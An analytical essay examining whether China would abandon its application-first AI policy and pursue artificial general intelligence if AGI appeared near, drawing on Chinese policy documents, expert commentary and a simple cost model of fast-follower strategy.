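# Would China turn to pursuing AGI if it appeared imminent?

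## What application-first means and what would count as a pivot

China and the United States build most of the world's strongest AI systems, but they describe their aims differently. Chinese state policy is application-first, meaning it prioritizes spreading existing AI through the economy over building the most capable model. The leading American companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In the Axios article *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) summed up American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence wins everything, and Chinese thinking as a concern with adoption and state control.

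That contrast describes policies that Chinese officials wrote when, judging by the documents, they did not expect AGI soon. The policies are therefore poor evidence of what China would do if AGI seemed near. Anyone who assumes that China would keep them, or that it would quickly abandon them, needs some further argument.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. It is the main reason some people think a small lead could quickly become a large one. Definitions of AGI also differ. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, repeats the commission's definition, under which AGI would surpass the best human minds at every task. AGI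 could seem years away under that definition even if it had already arrived under a looser one.

### The AI Plus plan

The central document of application-first policy is AI Plus, a programme dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later by the State Council (2025), China's cabinet. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

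These targets are narrower than they first appear. The State Council's list of smart devices includes AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars, household robots and wearables. VandeHei describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy, which is much more than the State Council promised. The target also doesn't depend on how good the best Chinese model is, so China could meet it in full with models a year behind the American ones.

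At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told a panel that AI Plus mentions neither AGI nor chips. He added, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, that the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on diffusion. He is right that the document never mentions AGI, but it does cover chips. Its ninth numbered point backs "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and faster progress on ultra-large computing clusters. Other points support research on model architectures, patient capital for AI investment and the training of leading researchers. So although the policy puts applications first, it already provides state backing for much of what a frontier effort would need.

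Fifteen months later the policy has not changed direction. At a news conference on 3 November 2026, officials of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning agency, said they would deepen AI Plus through 2030. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that they also said China had built more than 10,000 advanced smart factories. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a report of 1 December from the state news agency, gives an NDRC figure of over 80 per cent for AI penetration in key industries. This figure cannot measure progress toward the 2027 and 2030 targets, because it counts industries and the targets count devices and agents.

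Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, gave China Daily a reason for the emphasis on applications. Yang said the main obstacles to large-scale adoption in manufacturing are strict data and reliability requirements, differences between production lines, and cost, rather than the limits of large models. If that is right, a more capable model would do little to help officials reach their goal. But this diagnosis applies to today's models. An AI that could do the work of the engineers who adapt systems to each factory might remove several of those obstacles at once.

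### AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's broadest statement of its priorities, was released in March 2026 and runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in the same collection that AI has gone from one priority sector among many to the organising principle of a broad industrial transformation. The plan includes a national computing network, support for domestic chips, government purchases of computing services and AI Plus.

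The 15th Five-Year Plan gives AGI only a few words, encouraging work on possible paths toward it in a passage on algorithms, after AI agents and robots. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and the writer Johanna Costigan reads it that way in the DigiChina forum. But Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates it as "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is less new than that suggests, because Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* finds "general artificial intelligence" in the State Council's 2017 AI plan.

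Costigan points out that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the Government Work Report, which came out the same week and sets out the tasks for the coming year. She infers that policymakers regard AGI as a longer-term goal, worth researchers' time but not worth staking the country's future on.

The planners also treat chips as more urgent than AI models. They reserve "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for a list that includes integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not AI models. AI appears in the next section, among frontier sciences such as quantum technology, and the planners ask only for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters. In March 2026, the Chinese state was running something like an emergency programme for chips and an ordinary research programme for models.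 A pivot to AGI would need the chips first, so the emergency programme also helps prepare for one, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Who decides

Phrases like "China wants" or "Beijing thinks" lump together several groups of people. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, explains that real political power lies with the Communist Party, which exercises it through commissions of senior leaders and Party committees inside state bodies. The most important of these for science policy is the Central Science and Technology Commission. Its chair, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. The science ministry serves as the commission's office.

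Below the Party leadership, the State Council issues the major development plans, including those of 2017 and 2025. The NDRC leads the implementation of AI Plus. According to Sheehan, it also coordinates AI policy across the ministries, though the leadership has never made this role public and outsiders do not know how well it works. The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. The industry ministry handles industrial uses.

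One episode shows how an instruction passes down this chain. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, which Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes. Xi Jinping said there that AI development must make full use of the "new national system", the Party's term for concentrating state and private resources on a chosen technology. Less than six weeks later the industry ministry's leaders met to turn his instructions into a programme, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's New National System*. They produced a roadmap for embedding AI in industry, and AI Plus followed in August. The bureaucracy can respond within weeks, but here the language of national mobilisation led to an adoption plan, so that language alone is not a sign of a turn toward AGI.

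Local governments have their own interests. The State Council told them to adapt AI Plus to local conditions, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing for talent and high-tech investment. Many of them adopt the national targets. The AI plan for Chongqing, a large south-western city, *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026), contains the same 90 per cent target for 2030 and a goal of 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries. Officials responsible for meeting such targets would have little reason to give up chips or money for a distant research project until their superiors changed the targets.

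Private companies train most of China's leading models, and their aims may differ from the state's. DeepSeek's chief executive has said publicly that he wants to build AGI. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in the DigiChina forum that the state makes some choices cheaper than others rather than directing firms to build particular models or adopt particular chips. Sun cites a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI processors. A Chinese company racing toward AGI with its own money therefore does not show that the state has decided to pivot, and the state could substantially redirect companies without issuing an order. Company and state efforts may also become harder to tell apart, since the NDRC said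 in November that it would support firms in leading national science and technology projects.

### Degrees of pivot

A pivot is a deliberate state decision to move compute, money and researchers toward AGI to the detriment of other aims. Doubling the AI research budget while everything else also grows would be ordinary growth, because the state would not have to choose between aims.

Such a decision could involve different levels of commitment. The weakest is a declared aim, where the Party leadership names AGI as a national goal, ideally with a date and a body responsible for it. The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan falls short even of this, because "exploring" paths to AGI doesn't commit anyone to achieving it. Declarations are also easy to make, and leaders might make one to reassure investors or impress Washington.

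A shift of resources goes further, and some groups would lose out. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so a serious attempt at the frontier would probably mean taking them from firms that use them to serve customers, or from the AI Plus pilot projects, and giving them to a few very large training runs. Researchers and state investment funds would have to move as well.

The deepest pivot would be a reorganised national programme, in which the Party put the main laboratories, their chips and their staff under a single command and overrode the companies' own plans. The degrees of pivot need not come in order. The government might reorganise the laboratories in secret if it feared provoking the United States, or announce a pivot for the prestige and change very little.

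### Senses of "imminent"

The question leaves open who would have to think AGI was imminent. American laboratories already say that it is close. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months, and in February Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called AGI "a near-term thing." Costigan, who collected both remarks, notes that the heads of these companies stand to gain whether they meet their timelines or miss them. Officials in Beijing can see that too, and may discount the executives' predictions.

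Measurements are harder to dismiss than companies' claims. Outsiders can track how long a task AI can complete without help, or how much of a laboratory's own research it carries out. These figures might suggest that AGI is near, or that it isn't, whatever companies say.

Neither of these will change how China uses its chips unless it changes what the Chinese leadership believes. The leadership's belief is the sense of "imminent" that matters most for a pivot, and the hardest for outsiders to observe. It could lag the measurements by a year if officials dismissed American claims as salesmanship, or get ahead of them if one alarming event persuaded a handful of top leaders.

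### Three readings of the present policy

Observers who agree about these documents still disagree about the reasons behind them. On one view, application-first is a lasting preference. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than to reach AGI. If so, news that AGI was close might change little.

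A second view is that the policy is a hedge by a fast follower, a competitor that lets others bear the cost of discovery and then copies what works. China's shortage of compute partly supports this view. Yutong Zhang, the president of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, said on the Davos panel that her firm had known from its first day that it did not have "the luxury to just scale up the compute". A country in that position might well praise diffusion because that is what its compute allows. Luong says it is an open question whether the policy reflects a genuine preference or an adaptation to necessity. If the policy is a hedge, imminent AGI would end it.

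The third view is that the Chinese state already wants AGI, so the question rests on a mistaken premise. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing is combining diffusion and AGI in a single state-directed project rather than choosing between them. If so, China would not need to change its aim, only to decide how much compute, money and talent to divert to AGI from everything else.

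## The view that application-first is a lasting preference

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, is a leading proponent of the view that Beijing's emphasis on applications is a real choice. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he rejects the idea of a single AI race and describes a Chinese industry that competes on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world.

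By efficiency he means getting more out of fewer chips. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute, because its designers found a way for the model to relate each word to the others with less computation. On adoption, Chinese companies release most of their leading models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. These have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Physical integration covers robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, announced that it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

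A country can be good at all this without having decided against AGI, so the argument also depends on evidence about what officials want. In his congressional testimony of April 2026, Chan acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about achieving AGI, but he cited the national AI programmes since 2017 as evidence that policymakers do not share that goal. Two months later, in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is industry slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

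Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke had made a similar argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they even considered it desirable. The leaders wanted an economy that no longer depended on low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in an AGI version of the Manhattan Project. They concluded that the race to AGI was among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

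The essay is more than a year old, and its main claim is that China "is not presently racing towards AGI". That can be true even if the preference for applications doesn't last.

### Ends and feasibility

The case for this view mixes claims about what Chinese leaders want from AI, such as growth or social order, with claims about whether present methods can produce AGI, and how soon. For now, both kinds of claim lead to the same policy. An official who has no use for AGI and one who wants it but expects it in 2050 could both approve AI Plus. Strong evidence that AGI was a year away would give the second official a reason to abandon the plan but wouldn't change the first official's mind.

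China's leaders could keep the same goals and still abandon the application-first policy. If they wanted only economic growth, for example, they might decide, on learning that AGI was near, that building it was the quickest way to get that growth. The policy would last only if AGI served their goals badly, or if they could reach those goals just as well by letting someone else build it first.

Chan's own explanation rests heavily on beliefs that evidence could change. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), he gives three reasons for Beijing's lack of interest. People in China are uncertain about the pace of progress and whether today's methods lead to AGI. They do not assume that the first country to reach it wins everything. And policymakers think of AI as something like electricity or the internet, rather than a break in human history.

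### Gains that come from diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a theory behind the comparison with electricity. He studies general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he distinguishes a state's ability to produce new advances from its ability to spread them through many productive processes, and argues that the latter matters especially for technologies like AI. His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In one case, as summarised by the Swiss bank UBS, Britain led early in steam power, but the United States and Germany eventually overtook it. In an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding describes a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades.

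If Ding is right, a government that puts adoption ahead of having the best model is pursuing the larger benefit. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* offers this as an alternative to the view that China is settling for second best, and calls the policy "a sincere and potentially well-founded judgment" about where the benefits will go. The essay traces the outlook to Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which predicted that after a breakthrough the advantage would pass from elite researchers to large numbers of ordinary engineers. Lee also thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

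Ding does not think China is good at diffusion. He finds a significant gap between its ambitions and its record, partly because Chinese firms have been slow to adopt earlier information technologies. This gap gives Beijing more reason to work on adoption, but it also means that Ding's work does not support the claim that the Chinese strategy is winning.

Strong evidence of AGI could weaken Ding's theory. Unlike steam engines, AI might be able to install itself and design better versions of itself. Diffusion might then take years instead of decades, and the country with the best model and enough chips to run it might also adopt it fastest. But factories, power stations and robots would still take time to build, however capable the software. Adoption would also still matter. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked on the Brookings podcast what use a record-breaking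 model is if it stays locked in a lab. So a Chinese official who accepted Ding's theory could go on investing in adoption after learning that AGI was near, but he could no longer assume that getting it late would do China little harm.

### Growth and a shrinking workforce

China's economic problems give its leaders practical reasons to want AI in factories soon. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a New York Times podcast interview, Chan says the country's labour force peaked more than a decade ago. The economy still depends on manufacturing, and young people don't want factory jobs. Robots are one way to make up for the missing workers. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian says the state probably has these gaps in mind when it backs embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots and other machines.

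The same economy is short of office jobs. Chan puts youth unemployment at about 17 per cent, with more than 12 million new graduates entering the job market in 2026. Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the drive to embed AI throughout society could speed up social unrest as well as growth. A government worried about unemployed graduates has some reason to prefer machines that do factory work to machines that can do everything a graduate can.

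These needs matter in their own right, and China's workforce will keep shrinking whatever news about AGI comes from American laboratories. But a government short of workers seems to have little reason to turn down a technology that could do most kinds of work. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. By that definition, AGI is close to being the most useful application possible, which makes the two policies harder to tell apart. The economic argument therefore supports application-first only while AGI looks distant or too expensive. The exception is that leaders who feared mass layoffs more than labour shortages might want AGI to arrive slowly, though abstaining would not slow down American companies.

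### Doubts about larger language models

Many American laboratories expect to reach AGI by giving language models more compute and then having AI automate the research. Prominent Chinese scientists, whose views Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has collected, have described a different route. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese robotics research at Tsinghua University, expects AI to learn first from talking with people, then from acting in virtual environments, and finally from acting in the physical world. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, thinks robotics is crucial for AI to understand physical reality, although he expects large models to remain the foundation. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, wants machines to acquire values by living among people. These views all imply a slow approach to AGI, because robots have to learn from the physical world in real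 time.

These ideas have reached the top of the Party. Professor Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session on AI. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI would have to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, not just process data.

Qian points out that the theory is also convenient, since a country with few advanced chips and a large robotics industry has an incentive to believe that intelligence depends more on robots than on chips. She thinks the chip shortage, policy and sincere conviction have probably developed together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the doubt would remain if China had all the chips it wanted.

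Of the reasons for application-first, this one would weaken the fastest. It is a belief about feasibility, and a software system that could do its own developers' work would be strong evidence against it. The scientists could still say that such a system was not AGI because it had no body, and leaders who listened to them might react late. But Zhang, Yao and Zhu want to build AGI and disagree with the Americans about how. If a faster route appeared, they might well urge Beijing to take it.

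Opinion in the Chinese AI industry is already shifting toward AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists and reported that the old certainty that China is not AGI-pilled was weakening. One of them, Martin Chorzempa, told him that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe. Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies, and China's leadership may think differently.

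### Technology the Party can control

The Communist Party wants to govern whatever AI China builds. Developers must register models in advance and follow censorship rules, and VandeHei describes officials as intent on AI use they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces this desire for control to China's modern history, in which science rescued the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse while an authoritarian state tried to keep hold of a rapidly changing society. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue machines.

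Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in a July 2026 DigiChina forum, calls "controllability" a constant theme of Chinese AI policy, and says the word can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. That month Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Arcesati thinks he probably meant AI systems going wrong, but she doubts that China's leaders worry about this in the way Western safety researchers do.

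The Party's wish for control is a goal in itself, and it would grow stronger as AGI approached. A system that could outthink its operators would threaten a party that tolerates no rival. But the same wish could lead China either to hold back from AGI or to pursue it. AGI belonging to an American company would also be outside the Party's control, and leaders who feared that more than their own machines would have a strong motive to build one. Predicting a pivot would therefore require knowing which loss of control they fear more. The preference for domestic technology complicates the prediction further, because it discourages buying American chips, which may be the quickest way to train a very large model.

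### What official silence shows

Much of the evidence that Chinese leaders are indifferent to AGI is that they seldom mention it, but governments do not announce everything they want. The Jamestown Foundation argues that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". Qian gives a more concrete reason to distrust official wording. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own activity back into training, and said it had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Many technical readers would call this a step toward recursive self-improvement, but the institute never used that term and presented the work as serving the AI Plus adoption targets.

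The Jamestown Foundation's argument is weak by itself, since one could say that almost any ambitious speech about AI presupposes AGI. Qian's example is harder to dismiss. But it shows that a laboratory can pursue such research under an application-first policy, and one laboratory's work does not reveal the leadership's aims.

Chan replies that the silence is not complete. Municipal governments use the Chinese term for AGI in their plans, state-run institutes have it in their names, and nobody stops company founders from talking about it. A government hiding an AGI programme would probably be more careful. He also points out that, as of February 2026, Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, had not taken over the data centres of companies like Alibaba and Tencent, and was encouraging firms to give their models away. A state in a hurry to build AGI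 would have done the opposite in each case. Finally, he doubts that American intelligence would miss the construction and electricity use that a programme of that size would involve.

This is good evidence against a secret sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence against the possibility that Beijing wants AGI eventually and is prepared to wait until it can build it with Chinese chips. A government with that plan would also limit imports and leave the data centres alone.

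### What Beijing would do with a year's warning

If application-first is a lasting preference, news that AGI was a year away would change the pace of Chinese policy but not its direction. Officials would keep the AI Plus targets and try to get the new capabilities into factories, hospitals and government offices as soon as they could obtain them. They would keep protecting domestic chipmakers even if this delayed Chinese laboratories by several months. Companies would keep their own data centres, and those that wanted to race for AGI would do so mostly with their own money. Regulators would test new models more strictly. Beijing would also have reason to talk to Washington about the dangers, since, according to The Wire China, there is a strong Chinese appetite for cooperation on risk.

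Chan tested part of this prediction on the New York Times podcast by imagining that China had the best American chips. He guessed that Beijing would still run its current strategy, only on a larger scale. The example is relevant to whether the chip shortage explains the policy, and Chan accepts that it partly does. It does not show what China's leaders would do if they changed their minds about AGI, because it gives them more chips but leaves their beliefs the same. When the host, Ross Douthat, asked about a runaway acceleration in the United States, Chan said only that seizing Taiwan's chip factories would come too late, because the chips that mattered would already be running in American data centres, and that China would be more or less out of options. He did not predict that Beijing would keep its current strategy in that case.

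The prediction that China would keep putting applications first therefore depends on its leaders believing that second place is tolerable. Many in the Chinese AI industry believe it is. At a Tsinghua University summit in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist said that "once a technical path is validated, Chinese teams can rapidly replicate" it, and gave electric cars as an example. If China's leaders still believed this with AGI a year away, they could keep putting applications first even if they cared about AGI.

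China might also keep prioritizing applications for a while because its leaders are slow to recognize that AGI is near. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's leaders assess the evidence without that conclusion in mind. They might need several months to accept what American laboratories already assumed, and outsiders could easily mistake that delay for a lasting preference.

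## The view that it is a fast follower's hedge

A government can want AGI and still put applications first, provided it expects to copy AGI soon after someone else builds it. On this view, China's leaders are letting American companies pay for the failed experiments and the first enormous data centres, and will pursue AGI themselves once the results are known.

### Gwern's argument and its source

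The best-known version is a November 2024 comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, on Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In that article, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised a congressional commission for proposing a Manhattan Project for AGI, but left open whether China was racing toward AGI. Gwern wrote that it was not. In Gwern's account, Chinese scientists avoid daring research but do excellent follow-up work once the government gives them a clear target, and nobody there would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic support from the very top. China would let the Americans go first, "scoop up the results" and outcompete them on cost, as the Chinese carmaker BYD has done to Tesla.

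Gwern went on to imagine a scenario in which the United States shows off AGI, Xi "realizes how badly he screwed up" and declares a national emergency, and China sets out to build its own within a year. The comment, which Gwern later turned into *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, was a challenge to Americans who favour a race to say what they would do with that year. They could try to sabotage Chinese programmes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. If Washington would do nothing drastic, coming first would gain it little. This argument is reassuring for Beijing, because a follower loses little by being a year late if the leader won't use the year to shut it out.

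Gwern was drawing on *Letter from Shanghai* (Hsu, 2024), a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, about a three-week trip to China. Hsu reported "quiet confidence" about AI, which Gwern took to mean apathy and a belief that China could catch up a few years later. Commenting on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024), 1a3orn called this a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and posted the transcript. Hsu had said that people in China did not expect to "fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and that there were national plans for the data centres, chips and power. He later added that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, though nobody in the top government posts believed in an approaching singularity.

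1a3orn was right about this. Hsu described a follower that intends to stay close, and Gwern described one that could be years late without serious harm. The difference matters because a country a few months behind can wait for proof that AGI works, while one several years behind would have to start much earlier. Hsu's report is also weak evidence about China's leaders, because the confident people he listed were scientists, technologists, investors and business people.

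Two months after Gwern's comment, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model. In the discussion around *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, critics argued that people who had said China wasn't racing were wrong. Lovely replied that he had only said the commission offered no evidence of a race, and that it wasn't clear DeepSeek had falsified Gwern's view. R1 fits the theory fairly well, since it came from a private company and followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by about four months. But it makes Gwern's "few years" look far too long. By September 2026, most of the experts VandeHei spoke to put China about half a year behind.

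### Forecasts of a Chinese awakening

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought China could start late. In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, he argued that once the Party "wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear way to compete, by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought China's chips were already good enough, since it could make them at 7 nanometres, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He expected the main limit on the largest training clusters to be industrial, above all the 100 gigawatts of power that a trillion-dollar cluster would need. In a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He argued that American algorithms might soon give as much advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could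 steal them, or a finished model. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

Aschenbrenner's point about electricity has held up well. VandeHei cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. The forecast about chips looks weaker, because Huawei remains far behind Nvidia despite state help. Aschenbrenner also ranked Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories, and expected that to change when the Party mobilised. Chinese companies have since come much closer to the leading American laboratories without a mobilisation. That makes a late start look more feasible and gives Beijing less reason to hurry.

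*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, dates China's awakening to mid-2026. At that point China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind the leading American laboratory. The General Secretary distrusts software companies, but Party hawks persuade him to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their findings, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The collective soon uses nearly half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. According to the scenario's summary, this site has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about the same as one top American laboratory. China still falls behind, because its weaker models are less help with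 research, and in February 2027 its spies steal the best American model.

The scenario's date for the awakening has passed without any visible programme of this kind. In spring 2026, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported no concerted government move to centralise compute. That July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Three of the four contributors put the chance that the state would keep such a model for itself at between 10 and 20 per cent. One of them thought the crackdown on technology companies had taught Xi that the state can't be relied on to produce breakthroughs. The fourth, Irene Zhang, put the chance at 45 per cent. She pointed to China's long history of secret strategic projects and noted that nobody knows with confidence how much AI compute China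 has. A smaller programme than the one in the scenario could therefore exist unseen.

The scenario did get the six-month gap about right. American progress may have been slower than the scenario assumed, so a missed date doesn't show that Beijing would ignore AGI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, had moved his forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is still later than the scenario's 2027. Meanwhile, some of China's awakening to AGI took place in companies. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, described Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI in June.

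### What China gains and risks by waiting

If AGI comes late or never, the country that bet less on it will look prudent. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary argue that the United States is optimising for one path, which depends on high-end chips, huge data centres and ever larger models. A disappointment could bring down the valuations that fund this path. China is making smaller investments in manufacturing and consumer services, where it expects AI to bring returns sooner. Gray and Gary add that early productivity gains could help pay for better models and infrastructure later. An application-first policy could therefore prepare a country for a later attempt at AGI, though they don't claim that Beijing is waiting for it.

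China's gains from focusing on applications are uncertain. Gray and Gary compare three surveys. One from 2024 found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. Another, from March 2025, found equal use in the two regions. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 per cent of China's working-age population used the technology, against 26.3 per cent of America's. China has a clear lead in factory robots, with about two million in operation in 2024 against fewer than 400,000 in the United States. But if American firms adopt AI just as fast while also building the best models, China gains very little by giving up the frontier.

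China's strategy also depends on American cooperation. The CSIS essay counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. Washington could cut off their access to this source of money in a crisis, when a follower would most need it.

### When waiting pays

A simple model shows what the decision to wait depends on. Let C be the extra cost to China of trying to lead instead of following, including the applications it would have to give up. Let p be the chance that whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage, and L the loss to China from coming second in that case. If trying to lead would guarantee first place, waiting pays when

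C > p × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading would cost China an extra $400 billion and that coming second to a lasting American advantage would cost it $4 trillion. If waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of that outcome, the expected loss is $200 billion and China should wait. If the chance is 25 per cent, the expected loss is $1 trillion and China should try to lead. The break-even point is 10 per cent, so Beijing could pivot while still thinking a lasting American advantage unlikely. Leaders who thought permanent subordination to the United States would be far worse than a $4 trillion loss would pivot at a lower chance.

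The model leaves out the possibility that China tries to lead and fails, so it overstates the case against waiting. If a pivot has only a one-in-four chance of saving China from second place, the benefit of trying is a quarter as large, and the threshold for pivoting rises from 10 to 40 per cent. A country short of chips therefore has good reason to wait for stronger evidence than a country with plenty of them would need.

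If a large cluster takes two years to build and convincing evidence of AGI appears only one year before AGI arrives, a follower that waits for that evidence will start too late. A sensible follower would start early on whatever takes longest to get. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" plan that starts with working hard to catch up in chip production.

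Most of the disagreement about waiting is about p. Aschenbrenner thinks it is high. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if AI rapidly improved itself. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues the opposite, that competitors can and will replicate AGI, just as the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That comparison supports waiting less than it seems to, because the Soviet Union started its bomb project during the war, before anyone had proved that a bomb would work. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that AI could be an exception if it improved its own intelligence in a fast feedback loop, though he doubts this would happen while compute is often the limit.

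The model also implies that believing in AGI is not enough to make China pivot. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI but not a leap far beyond it. Leaders who shared that view could accept that AGI was a year away and still expect to copy it without lasting harm. They would change their minds if they saw AI improving itself so quickly that followers kept falling further behind.

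### Whether China has a choice

A less flattering explanation for the application-first approach is that China lacks the chips to do anything else. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scaling up compute. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

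A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation for China's restraint. If it were, Beijing would not have limited imports of Nvidia's chips, and it would have pooled the chips its companies hold. The shortage fits more naturally into the case for waiting. With such a small supply, China would have to take chips from other uses to train models, and its attempt to lead would be less likely to succeed.

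The three explanations can be separated by what China would do if its chip supply or its leaders' beliefs changed.

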